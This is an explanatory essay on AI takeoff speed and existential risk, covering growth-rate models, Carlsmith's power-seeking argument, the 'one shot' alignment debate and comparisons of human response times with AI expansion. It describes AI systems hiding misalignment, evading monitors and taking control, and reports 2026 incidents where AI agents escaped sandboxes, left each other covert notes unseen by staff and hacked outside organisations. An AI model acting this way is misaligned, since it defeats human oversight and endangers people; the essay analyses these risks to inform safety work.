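# How Fast Would AI Have to Expand to Be an Existential Risk? Takeoff Speed and the Physical Limits on Growth

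## Takeoff and the three speeds it can refer to

*Takeoff* is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed refers to how long that period lasts. It usually starts at artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI able to do nearly all the mental work that people do, and ends at superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of that work. Guesses about its length range from minutes to centuries, partly because people are timing different things.

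The length of a takeoff matters because an AI system may turn out misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. A weak misaligned system is a nuisance, but a very capable one might gain control of what humanity depends on, such as electricity, food supply, weapons and the computer networks behind them, and use it all for its own ends. People might die out, or survive with no say in their future and no way to get it back. There is time to notice and correct the problem if AI goes from harmless to unstoppable over thirty years, but probably not if it does so in a week.

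In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suspects that most of the remaining disagreement about AI risk is over how quickly AGI would change the physical world. Many people who are fairly relaxed about the risk now expect AGI within a few years, but they expect it to take a very long time to change the physical world.

### Three clocks

Takeoff can refer to three kinds of change, which can happen at different speeds. The ability speed is how fast AI gets better at mental work. The economic speed is how fast AI changes what the world produces. The physical speed is how fast machines, factories and energy supply multiply.

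Suppose that in January an AI company has a system as good as its best engineers. It sets 100,000 copies to work on better training methods, and by July the newest version is far better than any engineer alive. The world's stock of power stations, chip factories and robots has hardly changed in that time, because a power station takes years to build, whereas a program can be copied in minutes. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, modelled the build-out that would follow if AGI arrived today. In his model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in another two, and the economy's overall production takes several years to double for the first time. Binder assumed no new technology and no superintelligence, so a much smarter AI might expand faster, though it is hard to say by how much.

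The classic picture of a fast takeoff is staggered in the same way. As Cotra describes it, AI that improves AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months, while physical technology barely advances. The superhuman AI then produces, in months or even days, inventions that would have taken people centuries.

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* similarly distinguishes *capabilities takeoff*, the rise in what AI could do, from *impact takeoff*, the rise in what it actually does to some part of the world. Davidson's rough guess is that it will take three years to get from AI that could readily do 20% of the world's mental work (weighted by economic value) to AI that could do all of it. If the AI is well-behaved, Davidson expects its deployment to take about ten years to grow from 20% of economic tasks to more than 95%, since new technologies normally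 take decades to show up in growth figures and people about to lose their jobs will fight it. With misaligned AI, impact takeoff could instead be the faster of the two, because human decisions about deployment would hold back the AI's impact only until the AI systems realised that they could push those decisions aside, and its impact could then jump. Slow economic change is therefore less reassuring than it looks, because much of the slowness comes from human choices that a hostile AI would not respect.

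Forecast dates for different AI milestones can be decades apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, cites the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. The median respondent expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, but expected full automation of labour only in 2116. Both dates may be far too late given AI's progress since then, and question wording shifts the answers by a decade or more, but the 69-year gap is still striking. Sarma and colleagues attribute a good deal of the apparent disagreement about AGI to people forecasting different targets (capability, deployment, or the transformation of society), although plenty of disagreement remains when everyone uses the same definitions.

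### Growth rates and doubling times

The economic and physical clocks both measure growth, and growth rates are easiest to compare as doubling times. Something that grows continuously at a rate *g* per year is e^(*gt*) times its starting size after *t* years. It has doubled when e^(*gt*) = 2. The natural logarithm of 2 is about 0.69, so the doubling time is about 0.69/*g* years.

At the growth rate forecast for 2026, the world economy would double in about 23 years. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world growth at 3.5% for 2025 and in October 2026 forecast 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). Growth of 3.1% a year corresponds to a *g* of about 0.0305, and the doubling time is 0.69 divided by 0.0305. At the IMF's 2000–2019 average of 3.7%, reported in NCB Capital Markets' *IMF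 Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* (2026), the economy would double in about 19 years.

An economy that doubles every year has a *g* of 0.69. It grows by 100% a year rather than 69% because what it adds in January is already growing by February. Over ten years, an economy growing at 3.1% a year becomes 1.36 times as large, while one that doubles every year becomes 1,024 times as large.

| Growth over one year | *g* | Doubling time |
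|---|---|---|
| 3.1% (world economy, 2026 forecast) | 0.0305 | 23 years |
| 3.7% (world average, 2000–2019) | 0.036 | 19 years |
| 19% | 0.17 | 4 years |
| 50% | 0.41 | 1.7 years |
| 100% | 0.69 | 1 year |
| 3,000% | 3.4 | about 10 weeks |

The top row also describes the present. AI systems have begun to prove long-open theorems, and researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, as Binder notes. World economic growth in the same year is a little below its average for the first two decades of the century, and AI's contribution to it comes largely from spending on AI infrastructure. So far, AI's abilities have advanced much faster than the economy has grown.

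### Bostrom's definition and Christiano's

The older definition uses the ability clock. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, times the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, lists Bostrom's categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom also offers a simple formula for what sets the pace, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* reproduces:

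Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Takeoff is fast if the effort rises sharply, for example because the AI starts contributing to it, while further improvements get no harder to find.

This measure is hard to apply because nobody can say exactly when AI reaches "human level" or becomes "super". *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) instead measures takeoff by economic growth, which statisticians already track. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects a slow takeoff, which he defines in *Arguments about fast takeoff* as the economy doubling over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval. If the one-year doubling comes first, the takeoff is fast.

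A "slow" takeoff in this sense is still very fast by ordinary standards. If world output doubles in four years, it grows 19% a year, about six times the present rate. A slow takeoff can also be short. If the world's growth rate started at today's level and doubled every two years, a four-year doubling of output would finish just before the end of the seventh year, and the first one-year doubling would begin about halfway through the ninth. This counts as slow by Christiano's test, even though the economy would be doubling annually in under ten years. If the growth rate doubled every year instead, the takeoff would fall almost exactly on the line between slow and fast.

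Few accelerations in history count as fast by this measure. Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for any doubling that did not follow an earlier doubling over a period four times as long, and found only two. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, apparently with no doubling in the 24,000 years before, though records for that period are sparse. Both doublings happened in the early millennia of farming. Every later acceleration, including the Industrial Revolution, counts as slow.

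Economic growth has a serious weakness as a measure of takeoff speed, because it might not change before an AI kills everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and pessimistic writer on AI risk, made this argument in a written debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* had described the fast view as one in which growth jumps from 3% a year to 3,000% without pausing at 30%. Yudkowsky rejected that description. In his main scenario, "growth stays at 5%/year and then everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". Regulators, habits and institutions keep world output on its usual track until an AI capable of bypassing them all does so. Christiano replied that somewhat weaker AI will come first and will already have transformed the world, so the output figures will change beforehand. They disagree mostly about the years before superintelligence, since both expect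 very rapid change once it exists.

To avoid some of this, Cotra suggests measuring how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, the world makes in one calendar year once AI does all the scientists' thinking. On the fast view, the answer is centuries. Even on the view called "slow", the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years of automated science. Cotra thinks most sceptics hold neither view. They expect automated research to speed up progress modestly, or just to keep it from stalling, which amounts to no takeoff.

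### Continuous progress can be fast

A discontinuity is a jump in ability large enough that experience with earlier systems is a poor guide. People often treat "continuous" as a synonym for "slow", and Christiano's use of the word "slow" has added to the confusion. Sammy Martin's *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes the two with examples from older technology. Guns began as worse weapons than crossbows and overtook them through centuries of small inventions. Their improvement sped up enormously during the Industrial Revolution, but without a jump. Nuclear weapons did jump, because a chain reaction does not happen at all until several separate breakthroughs are in place. Powered flight jumped too, and Martin attributes this mostly to so few people working on it that one small team could make several advances in a row. Many people work on AI, so the case for a jump has to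 rest on AI resembling nuclear weapons, with some threshold below which very little works.

Yudkowsky thinks it does. In his exchange with Christiano, he argues that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but nowhere near 10% of human impact on the world. Christiano replies that evolution never selected for usefulness, whereas AI developers do, so AI's usefulness should rise more evenly. Yudkowsky objects that this shows only that the two cases differ, not how AI's usefulness will grow. That objection seems right, but it is also a reason not to rely heavily on the chimpanzee comparison.

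A takeoff with no jumps can still be very short. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares Davidson's forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but still steep. Davidson puts about 15% on a takeoff shorter than one year even if progress is perfectly continuous, and about 60% on one shorter than five. The estimate depends on how much more training computation it takes to get from AI that can do 20% of mental work to AI that can do all of it. It also depends on how fast "effective" computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, is growing by then. Davidson expects growth of at least fivefold a year, and possibly a hundredfold. Human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimp brains, which hints that the gap in computation could be as small as tenfold. A gap that size would close in 17 months at the lower growth rate and six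 months at the higher. Davidson's best guess is a 10,000-fold gap, which would take nearly six years at the lower rate and two at the higher.

Economic growth can speed up sharply even when AI's own growth rate is constant. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* splits the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. For example, if the AI part starts at a thousandth of world output and quadruples every year while the rest grows at 3%, total growth in successive years is about 3%, 4%, 7%, 19%, 58% and 142%. World output alone would show little unusual for the first three years. Christiano's test classes this as a fast takeoff because the first one-year doubling begins a few months before any four-year doubling is complete.

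Smooth progress may even bring superintelligence sooner. If AI helps a little with research early on and more each year, the acceleration starts now instead of waiting for a breakthrough. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* criticizes the term "slow takeoff" for this reason.

### Two explosions

Behind most forecasts of a fast takeoff lies a feedback loop, and there are two main candidates.

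In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI improves AI software, the better software does better research, and the loop speeds up without more chips. The speed here is how fast AI's abilities improve. Davidson expects less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, mainly because AGI would supply an enormous amount of labour for AI research. How far the loop goes depends on whether the growing workforce can keep up as improvements become harder to find.

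In an *industrial explosion*, automated industry builds more automated industry, so that physical output grows many times faster than today. The speed of this loop depends on how quickly physical production can happen. Binder argues that more factories would be of little use at present because nobody would be free to staff them, so rich economies consume about four-fifths of what they make. Once factories can also make their own workers, as robots and chips, most of the output can go into building more capacity. Binder estimates that a fully automated economy would double roughly every year with production methods no better than those of 2017.

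Either explosion could happen without the other. Binder's calculation requires AI only as capable as people, while a software explosion could in principle happen entirely inside existing data centres. But each would speed up the other. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for half a century, but they couldn't see and plan. Smarter software would make robots useful by giving them that ability, and it could also design better machines and the factories to make them. Industry would supply more chips and electricity, which would let more copies of the AI run and try more experiments.

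That feedback matters most if AI can't keep improving through software alone. In the slower of the two views Cotra describes, AI's self-improvement accelerates only after machines have taken over the whole chain of physical production behind AI. How fast AI's abilities grow would then depend on how fast physical production expands, and superintelligence would come only after the factories were built.

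## Where speed enters the arguments that AI could end humanity

The usual argument that AI could end humanity has five steps: somebody builds AI more capable than people, its goals differ from the ones its makers intended, it has reason to seek power, it takes control from humanity, and nobody can undo the result. The steps don't include a speed, but people who argue about them usually assume one. Comparing a fast and a slow version of each step shows where speed matters.

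The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gives the most careful version of the argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Carlsmith focuses less than some other writers on extremely rapid escalation, on AI that improves itself, or on one actor coming to dominate the world. The argument has six premises:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, and that beat the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy, engineering and persuasion.
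2. People have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned systems seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers all of humanity.
6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe.

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reproduces a wording of the disempowerment premise that concerns power-seeking "in aggregate". The premise therefore covers thousands of AI systems that each take a little power, as well as a single system that takes all of it.

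Carlsmith gives each premise a probability assuming the earlier ones are true, as David Thorstad notes in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. The Alignment Newsletter calls this a lower bound, because some routes to disaster don't satisfy all six premises. Carlsmith has since put the risk above 10%, according to *Summary existential risk from power-seeking AI*. Because the probabilities multiply, a slow takeoff that made one premise half as likely would halve the overall probability.

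### Running the steps slowly

A slow takeoff barely weakens the premises about building such AI. If getting from human-level AI to something far better takes thirty years instead of three, companies still have a product to sell at every stage. Governments would have longer to forbid the last stages, but more people would come to depend on AI in the meantime, so the extra time could make a ban more or less likely.

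More time weakens the alignment premise, because whether an AI ends up with the intended goals depends on how people train it, and thirty years of research should improve training more than three years would. How much more depends on whether lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones. Carlsmith's reasons for doubt are in the same summary. AI systems may hide their misalignment and interfere with attempts to monitor them. People may respond too slowly to a warning, or find the problem too hard. Many fixes may teach a system to avoid detection, in which case extra years would produce AI that looks safer than it is. Competition may also push companies to deploy risky systems even after clear warnings.

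Power helps with almost any long-term goal, so the premise that AI would seek power mostly holds at any takeoff speed. The exception is AI that cares only about the near future. As Katja Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, someone who mainly wants to win the timed chess game they are playing shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to get better at chess. Economic incentives to train AI with very distant goals may be limited, since people rarely plan a hundred years ahead.

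The slower a takeover would be, the further into the future an AI's goals must extend for it to have any reason to attempt one. For an AI with a goal it must reach within two years, seizing power is a useful first step if it takes two months, but pointless if it takes thirty years.

Speed also matters for AI systems that start out only loosely goal-directed. Some people expect such systems to gradually change themselves until they consistently pursue a single goal. Grace replies that any pressure in that direction has finite strength, and that nobody has established how quickly it would change them. If the change takes decades and developers replace their systems every year, it may never get far.

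### Taking control quickly or gradually

Speed matters most to whether AI could succeed. Grace describes two ways it might. In the rapid scenario, AI destroys humanity using powerful new technology or clever plans, perhaps after a burst of self-improvement. In the gradual one, AI systems accumulate money and influence because they are better than people at getting them, until they control the future.

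Grace's objection to the rapid route is that human power comes mostly from society and only slightly from individual intelligence. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took 100,000 people several years, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann working on it. An AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann might contribute a lot to one research project. But Grace argues that anyone who expects such an AI, working alone, to invent better weapons than a whole society can is off by a factor of roughly 100,000.

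This is a good argument against a single clever machine. But a company that can run 100,000 copies of its best AI system has as many minds as the Manhattan Project as soon as training ends. Grace accepts that a set of AI systems could together outdo a large number of people. The copies would still have to wait for experiments and construction. Grace also describes a world in which many tasks leave little room to improve on human performance. Science in that world has a brief golden age, after which it is "lightning fast" only in fields where thinking was the main bottleneck, and medicine is not one of them. But Grace guesses that there is a lot of room for improvement.

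The obstacles on the gradual route are mostly legal and economic. AI systems probably won't earn wages, so their owners will keep the proceeds of their work. They may also lack the rights that people use to trade or take part in politics. Employers will hesitate to give important jobs to a system whose values nobody can check. People will also have AI tools, which can narrow the gap between them and independent AI. An AI artist works much faster than a human artist did in 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than a human artist using AI in late 2022. If that gap stays small, humans will lose control more slowly. Governments could slow the process further by subsidising human involvement or putting AI systems at a disadvantage.

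These obstacles are weaker than they look, since most are rules and habits that last only while people maintain them. A misaligned AI that could steal money, or copy itself to computers its owners don't control, would not need anyone to grant it wages or rights. Grace also accepts that AI systems might take power in the long run if nothing else changes.

A slow takeoff still weakens the disempowerment premise more than any other. The Alignment Newsletter notes that correcting a misaligned system after deployment seems to require humans to have power at least comparable to the system's. In a takeoff lasting decades, humans have that much power for many years. The premise does not fail completely, because people can have the power to act and not use it.

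### "One shot" at alignment

Human extinction is irreversible whether it takes a week or a century, but speed matters for the failures that come before it, which people might survive and learn from. In 2025 this became central to a dispute over whether humanity gets only "one shot" at aligning superintelligence.

The phrase comes from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. One of their reasons is that people almost never solve a hard technical problem without learning from failed attempts, and a failed attempt at aligning superintelligence would be fatal.

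In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book in *Asterisk*, Clara Collier objected that this assumes today's AI is too different from superintelligence to teach us anything useful about it. If progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast, developers can practise on systems that increasingly resemble the dangerous one. Collier concluded that without "some radical discontinuity" it is very hard to believe that doom is certain, or that every attempt to prevent it must fail. She also noted that Yudkowsky once expected AI to spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, but AI has taken years to cross that range.

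Max Harms, who works at MIRI, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (IABIED stands for the book's title). Harms thinks an intelligence explosion is at least somewhat likely, but denies that the book's case depends on one. The book's fictional takeover story deliberately uses AI systems that can't improve themselves much and become vastly superintelligent only after humanity has lost control.

Harms argues that irreversibility alone means humanity gets only "one shot". If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth, with time for a single attempt to deflect it, the problem would be familiar to engineers, who already have spacecraft and a great deal of relevant knowledge. They would still get only one attempt, because everyone would die if it failed. Similarly, developers might learn something from a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, but they wouldn't gain experience with an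 AI strong enough to succeed. Harms agrees that a long, slow period of study would help, and favours slowing AI down.

Collier conceded part of the point in the comments. An earlier version of the review had said that everything in the book rested on an intelligence explosion, or "FOOM". She agreed that this was inaccurate, and the published review uses the term "fast takeoff" instead. She kept the narrower claim that the book's story makes sense only if there is a radical discontinuity between the first AGI and the systems before it. She also accepted that superintelligence would carry an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone, but objected to the book's certainty.

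Much of the argument that followed concerned whether the story contains a sudden jump. In the story, a company leaves an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and Sable works out how to escape. Collier read Sable as waking up with a new desire and a new ability. One commenter pointed out that, according to the book, AI models had already had thoughts in 2024 about avoiding retraining. However smoothly AI improves, some escape plan has to be the first to work. Collier replied that if Sable is only a stronger version of earlier systems, what developers learned from those systems should help them contain it.

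The best reply is that safeguards can fail suddenly even when ability rises smoothly. In one real case from the book, companies trained chatbots in English in late 2022 to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users were still getting round the training by asking in Portuguese. A monitoring tool could fail in a similar way if an AI gradually starts to think in terms the tool doesn't recognise. But the Portuguese loophole also supports Collier, because it wasn't catastrophic and developers could learn from it. A sudden failure leaves no second chance only if the AI is already strong enough to win.

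Another commenter rejected the idea of a single decisive system, comparing AI to genetic engineering that makes each generation of people a little smarter and healthier. Enhanced people would eventually hold most positions of power, but there would be no day when someone built "the superhuman". On this view, AI systems will also take on more control gradually, and people will fix each version's faults in the next one.

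A reply to this restated the argument without mentioning any particular system. In this version, the argument depends on whether anyone ever makes an attempt so critical that failure means losing control of the world. Someone who denies that there is only "one shot" has to show either that people could contain every failure along the way, or that they will be skilled enough by then to get the critical attempt right the first time.

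Gradual progress might even increase the number of critical attempts. Suppose that over a decade developers deploy fifty systems that are each strong enough to take over, and each has an independent 2% chance of being misaligned and trying to do so. The chance that none of them tries is 0.98^50, or about 36%. For the slow path to be safe, developers would have to learn enough between attempts to lower the 2% quickly.

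The point of no return could also come well before any takeover. In the same discussion, people argued that banning AI development would crash the stock market, and one estimated that AI supported more than a tenth of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Another participant said this objection to a ban barely existed five years earlier, and asked whether it would be weaker or stronger in another five.

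Harms seems right that the final failure is irreversible at any speed. But the claim that people will be unprepared for the critical attempt does depend on speed, or at least on earlier systems being poor guides to later ones. Doom is near-certain only if both claims are true. Collier also questioned whether every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world. That depends on the AI's opposition as well as its intelligence, and in a slow takeoff the defenders would have strong AI systems too.

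### A week, a year or a decade

An earlier exchange included numerical estimates of how quick a "fast" takeoff has to be. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Ben Garfinkel (2022) argued that people should be wary of relying on Yudkowsky's confident forecasts, such as his forecast that AI progress would be very discontinuous.

A critic replied that they couldn't recall any writing in which the case for AI risk required a fast takeoff. Garfinkel pointed to a 2016 debate in which Yudkowsky listed rapid gains in capability among the premises, and to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which has two chapters on fast takeoff before it discusses an AI's possible goals. The critic then agreed that a takeoff lasting between one week and ten years was a core premise of the classic arguments. They thought the difference between a week and a year was not very important, because doom seemed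 likely either way, although a year would allow a few more countermeasures. They considered five or more years at around human level a very different situation.

This premise is far weaker than the word "fast" suggests, because ten years is about 520 times as long as a week. It covers many takeoffs that other people call slow. Christiano's slow takeoff, for example, can bring the economy to annual doubling in under ten years. Someone can reject the idea that an AI would take over in an afternoon and still accept every premise of the classic argument.

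The difference between a week and several years matters much more for physical expansion. In Binder's model of an automated build-out, electricity generation takes about four years to double for the first time. If that is roughly right, a one-year takeoff would end with nearly the same power stations and factories it started with. A misaligned AI would then have to win with what people had already built, or with technology that spreads much faster than ordinary industry.

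Garfinkel later narrowed the complaint to the claim that the arguments made in the early and mid-2000s for fast takeoff had serious gaps, so very high confidence in it was unreasonable at the time. This claim leaves open how fast takeoff will be.

### Sceptics rarely cite physical limits

Sceptics seldom mention limits on energy, materials and construction, though these seem like an obvious reason to doubt a fast takeover. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI risk in episodes 1 to 493, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Two language models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, separately broke each guest's views into conclusions and the premises behind them. A third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compared the results and made the final decision. Two human reviewers then checked 200 of the resulting chains of reasoning and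 accepted 196 without reservation.

The models found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Koçak and colleagues also had the models group the chains by the mechanism each relied on. In total, 101 chains rely on the optimists' mechanisms. The table shows the three of these mechanisms with the most chains and the four most closely related to physical limits.

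| Reason to doubt existential risk from AI | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| There is no credible near-term path to superintelligence | 10 | 10 |
| The danger is human misuse, not AI acting on its own | 8 | 8 |
| AI did not evolve, so it lacks a drive to dominate | 6 | 5 |
| Computing infrastructure takes years to build, which prevents a fast takeover | 2 | 2 |
| Earth lacks the energy and materials for runaway AI | 1 | 1 |
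| Bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion | 1 | 1 |
| AI could not survive without human infrastructure | 1 | 1 |

The four physical reasons account for five chains out of 101. Even five is a generous count, since the one about bottlenecks is mainly about how intelligence and science work. Pessimists rely on speed much more. About 30 of their 115 chains involve technology advancing faster than people can control it, AI improving itself until people can't keep up, or progress outpacing safety work.

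These are counts of what guests on one podcast chose to mention, and they don't measure how good the reasons are. Guests who talk mostly about software may not think about power stations. The most common reason, that no path to superintelligence is in sight, is also much harder to defend now that AI systems prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. People who relied on it will need another reason, and the one based on physical limits to growth has had little public testing.

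The study also uses models to trace disagreements between individuals to their roots. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks the risk is overstated, expects superintelligence to arrive gradually. He expects developers to build systems as smart as a cat first and add guardrails as they go, and he thinks good AI systems can be used against any that go rogue. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks permanent control is impossible, compares it to writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable. The analysis identified three independent roots of their disagreement: whether AI's abilities will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable, and whether the history of countermeasures to new technology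 applies when there is no second chance.

### Possible, likely and nearly certain

People who defend "AI risk" may be claiming that AI could end humanity, that the chance of this is high, or that it is nearly certain. These claims call for different responses. Garfinkel points out that deciding to take AI risk seriously is not enough, because it matters a great deal whether the chance of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%.

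The argument that AI poses an existential risk doesn't depend on a particular takeoff speed. AI systems could gain control gradually over fifty years if people failed to correct them, because the systems hid their goals or because nobody wanted to give up the profits. A slow takeoff makes such a takeover less likely, but Carlsmith's premises don't rule it out.

The risk is high only if AI moves faster than people can correct it. Governments often take years to notice a problem, agree on it and act, so a takeoff of a few years could be fast enough for the risk to be high. If companies are racing and AI systems are good at hiding their faults, even a takeoff of ten or twenty years might leave too little time.

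Yampolskiy's argument for a high risk doesn't depend on speed. If AI strong enough to take over has a 1% chance of escaping control each year, the chance that it escapes within a century is about 63%. With this kind of risk, longer exposure is more dangerous unless people use the time to lower the annual risk.

Near-certainty is much harder to reach. If each of Carlsmith's six premises had a 95% probability, their combined probability would be only 74%. For a combined probability of 95%, each would need to be slightly above 99%. That much confidence is hard to justify in a slow takeoff, where people might contain a failure, stop building AI, or learn how to align it.

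A very fast takeoff or a large discontinuity would close off most of those escapes, because the AI's initial goals would be final. Harms suggests that Yudkowsky would instead argue that alignment is too hard. On this view, people would still fail after a decade of smooth progress, because their work, though relevant, would fall far short of what the problem requires. This argument doesn't depend on speed, but it requires showing that no amount of practice people are likely to get would be enough. Harms agrees with Collier that the book does not establish that doom is certain.

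Speed alone wouldn't establish that AI is an existential risk. If an AI went from human level to superintelligence in a day, people would have no time to correct its goals, but it would threaten humanity only if those goals were bad.

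## How fast expansion must be to outrun a response or a rival

Whether an expansion counts as fast depends on what it has to outrun. A fire that doubles in size every ten minutes will grow by about 40% before firefighters arrive from a station five minutes away, but it will be 64 times as large if the station is an hour away. A misaligned AI building its own industry would have to outrun both the people who could shut it down and any rivals whose industries were growing at the same time.

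### Reaction distance and stopping distance

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* sets out a four-step argument that AI could cause changes too fast for people to control. It compares the problem to driving, where even perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to react. First, advancing AI may bring very rapid changes in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. Second, people need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, so faster changes leave them with less control. Third, events could move so fast that people play almost no part in them. Fourth, a future that people don't keep steering will probably be bad by human standards.

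The last step looks weakest­, since AI systems with good goals might steer well at speeds that people can't follow.

The earlier steps hold regardless, and they cover several kinds of speed. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace. Developers may release new AI systems, and those systems may invent weapons and other technologies, faster than people ever produced inventions of similar importance. Society may also change faster as a result.

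The best objection that AI Impacts lists is that AI will also make it faster to notice and respond to dangers. How much this helps depends on which part of the response is slowest. If software spots a problem in a minute but a committee takes a month to decide what to do, faster detection won't help much.

Carlsmith, whom the same page quotes, worries that very little calendar time might pass between the first significant "warning shots" and highly capable AI, which would give researchers and decision-makers less time to act on the evidence.

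If an industry doubles every *T* days and a response takes *R* days to take effect, the industry will by then be 2^(*R*/*T*) times as large. How much a five-month delay matters therefore depends on the doubling time.

### Response times in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the agents had worked together for months beforehand inside OpenAI's own systems, leaving each other notes on a message board that employees had failed to notice.

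OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. When staff replayed the July records through the new system, it raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay was an easy test because the designers already knew what had happened. A more informative test came in September, when a model reached the live internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

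Stopping the model took much longer. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, they were unsure whether it should have. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. AI had made detection fast, and most of the delay came from human confusion and the lack of an off switch.

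OpenAI has since built the off switch, which *Control Room* describes as a central system that halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that the software running a model checks whether the job still has permission before the model produces output. The job doesn't have to cooperate, and if Control Room fails, every job loses permission.

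The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to act. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of issuing an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is of the most serious kind and staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, so the whole response should take about an hour. Pausing when staff are still unsure saves time compared with September, when uncertainty led to a delay.

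Governments work more slowly. New York will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, and California already requires reports within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also chosen 72 hours, according to CPO Magazine. A developer can't report what it hasn't noticed, so the months of secret notes would add to these limits. The limits also cover only the report, not any action the government takes in response.

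The European Union's response to the summer's break-ins shows that the next stage can take months. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose Claude models had hacked three organisations during tests, briefed the European Commission before going public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission asked the companies for information in October and received replies on 24 November. The Commission plans to open formal investigations in December or January, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, which would be about five months after the disclosure.

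The table shows how much growth would occur during each delay at three doubling times. The one-hour doubling time is an invented figure for AI copying itself onto computers it has broken into. An automated industry might double in roughly 1.2 years with today's production methods. The 16-day figure is a much more speculative estimate of what energy and materials might allow with better methods.

| Delay | Software doubling every hour | Industry doubling every 16 days | Industry doubling every 1.2 years |
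|---|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds (OpenAI's stop command) | 0.7% | almost none | almost none |
| 2.5 hours (September shutdown) | 5.7-fold | 0.5% | almost none |
| 72 hours (New York report) | runs out of computers | 14% | 0.5% |
| 15 days (California report) | runs out of computers | 92% | 2.4% |
| 5 months (EU investigation) | runs out of computers | about 700-fold | 27% |

Only an automatic or nearly automatic response could contain the software. One copy that doubles every hour becomes more than a billion copies in 30 hours, if it can find enough computers. OpenAI's stop command is quick enough, but it covers only jobs on the company's own research computers, so it wouldn't stop copies running elsewhere or a robot factory.

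Ordinary government could keep up with an industry that doubles every 1.2 years. Officials could take five months to open an investigation and another year to argue about it, and the industry would have grown less than threefold. If the industry doubled every 16 days, it would grow about 700-fold in the first five months, which would be disastrous unless it had started out tiny. An industry that started with a millionth of the world's industrial output would still make less than a thousandth of it after that much growth.

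The EU's five months are only a rough guide to how fast governments could act. Officials were looking into incidents that had already ended, and they would probably move faster if they saw an emergency in progress. But the five months only covers opening an investigation, and stopping something would take further action.

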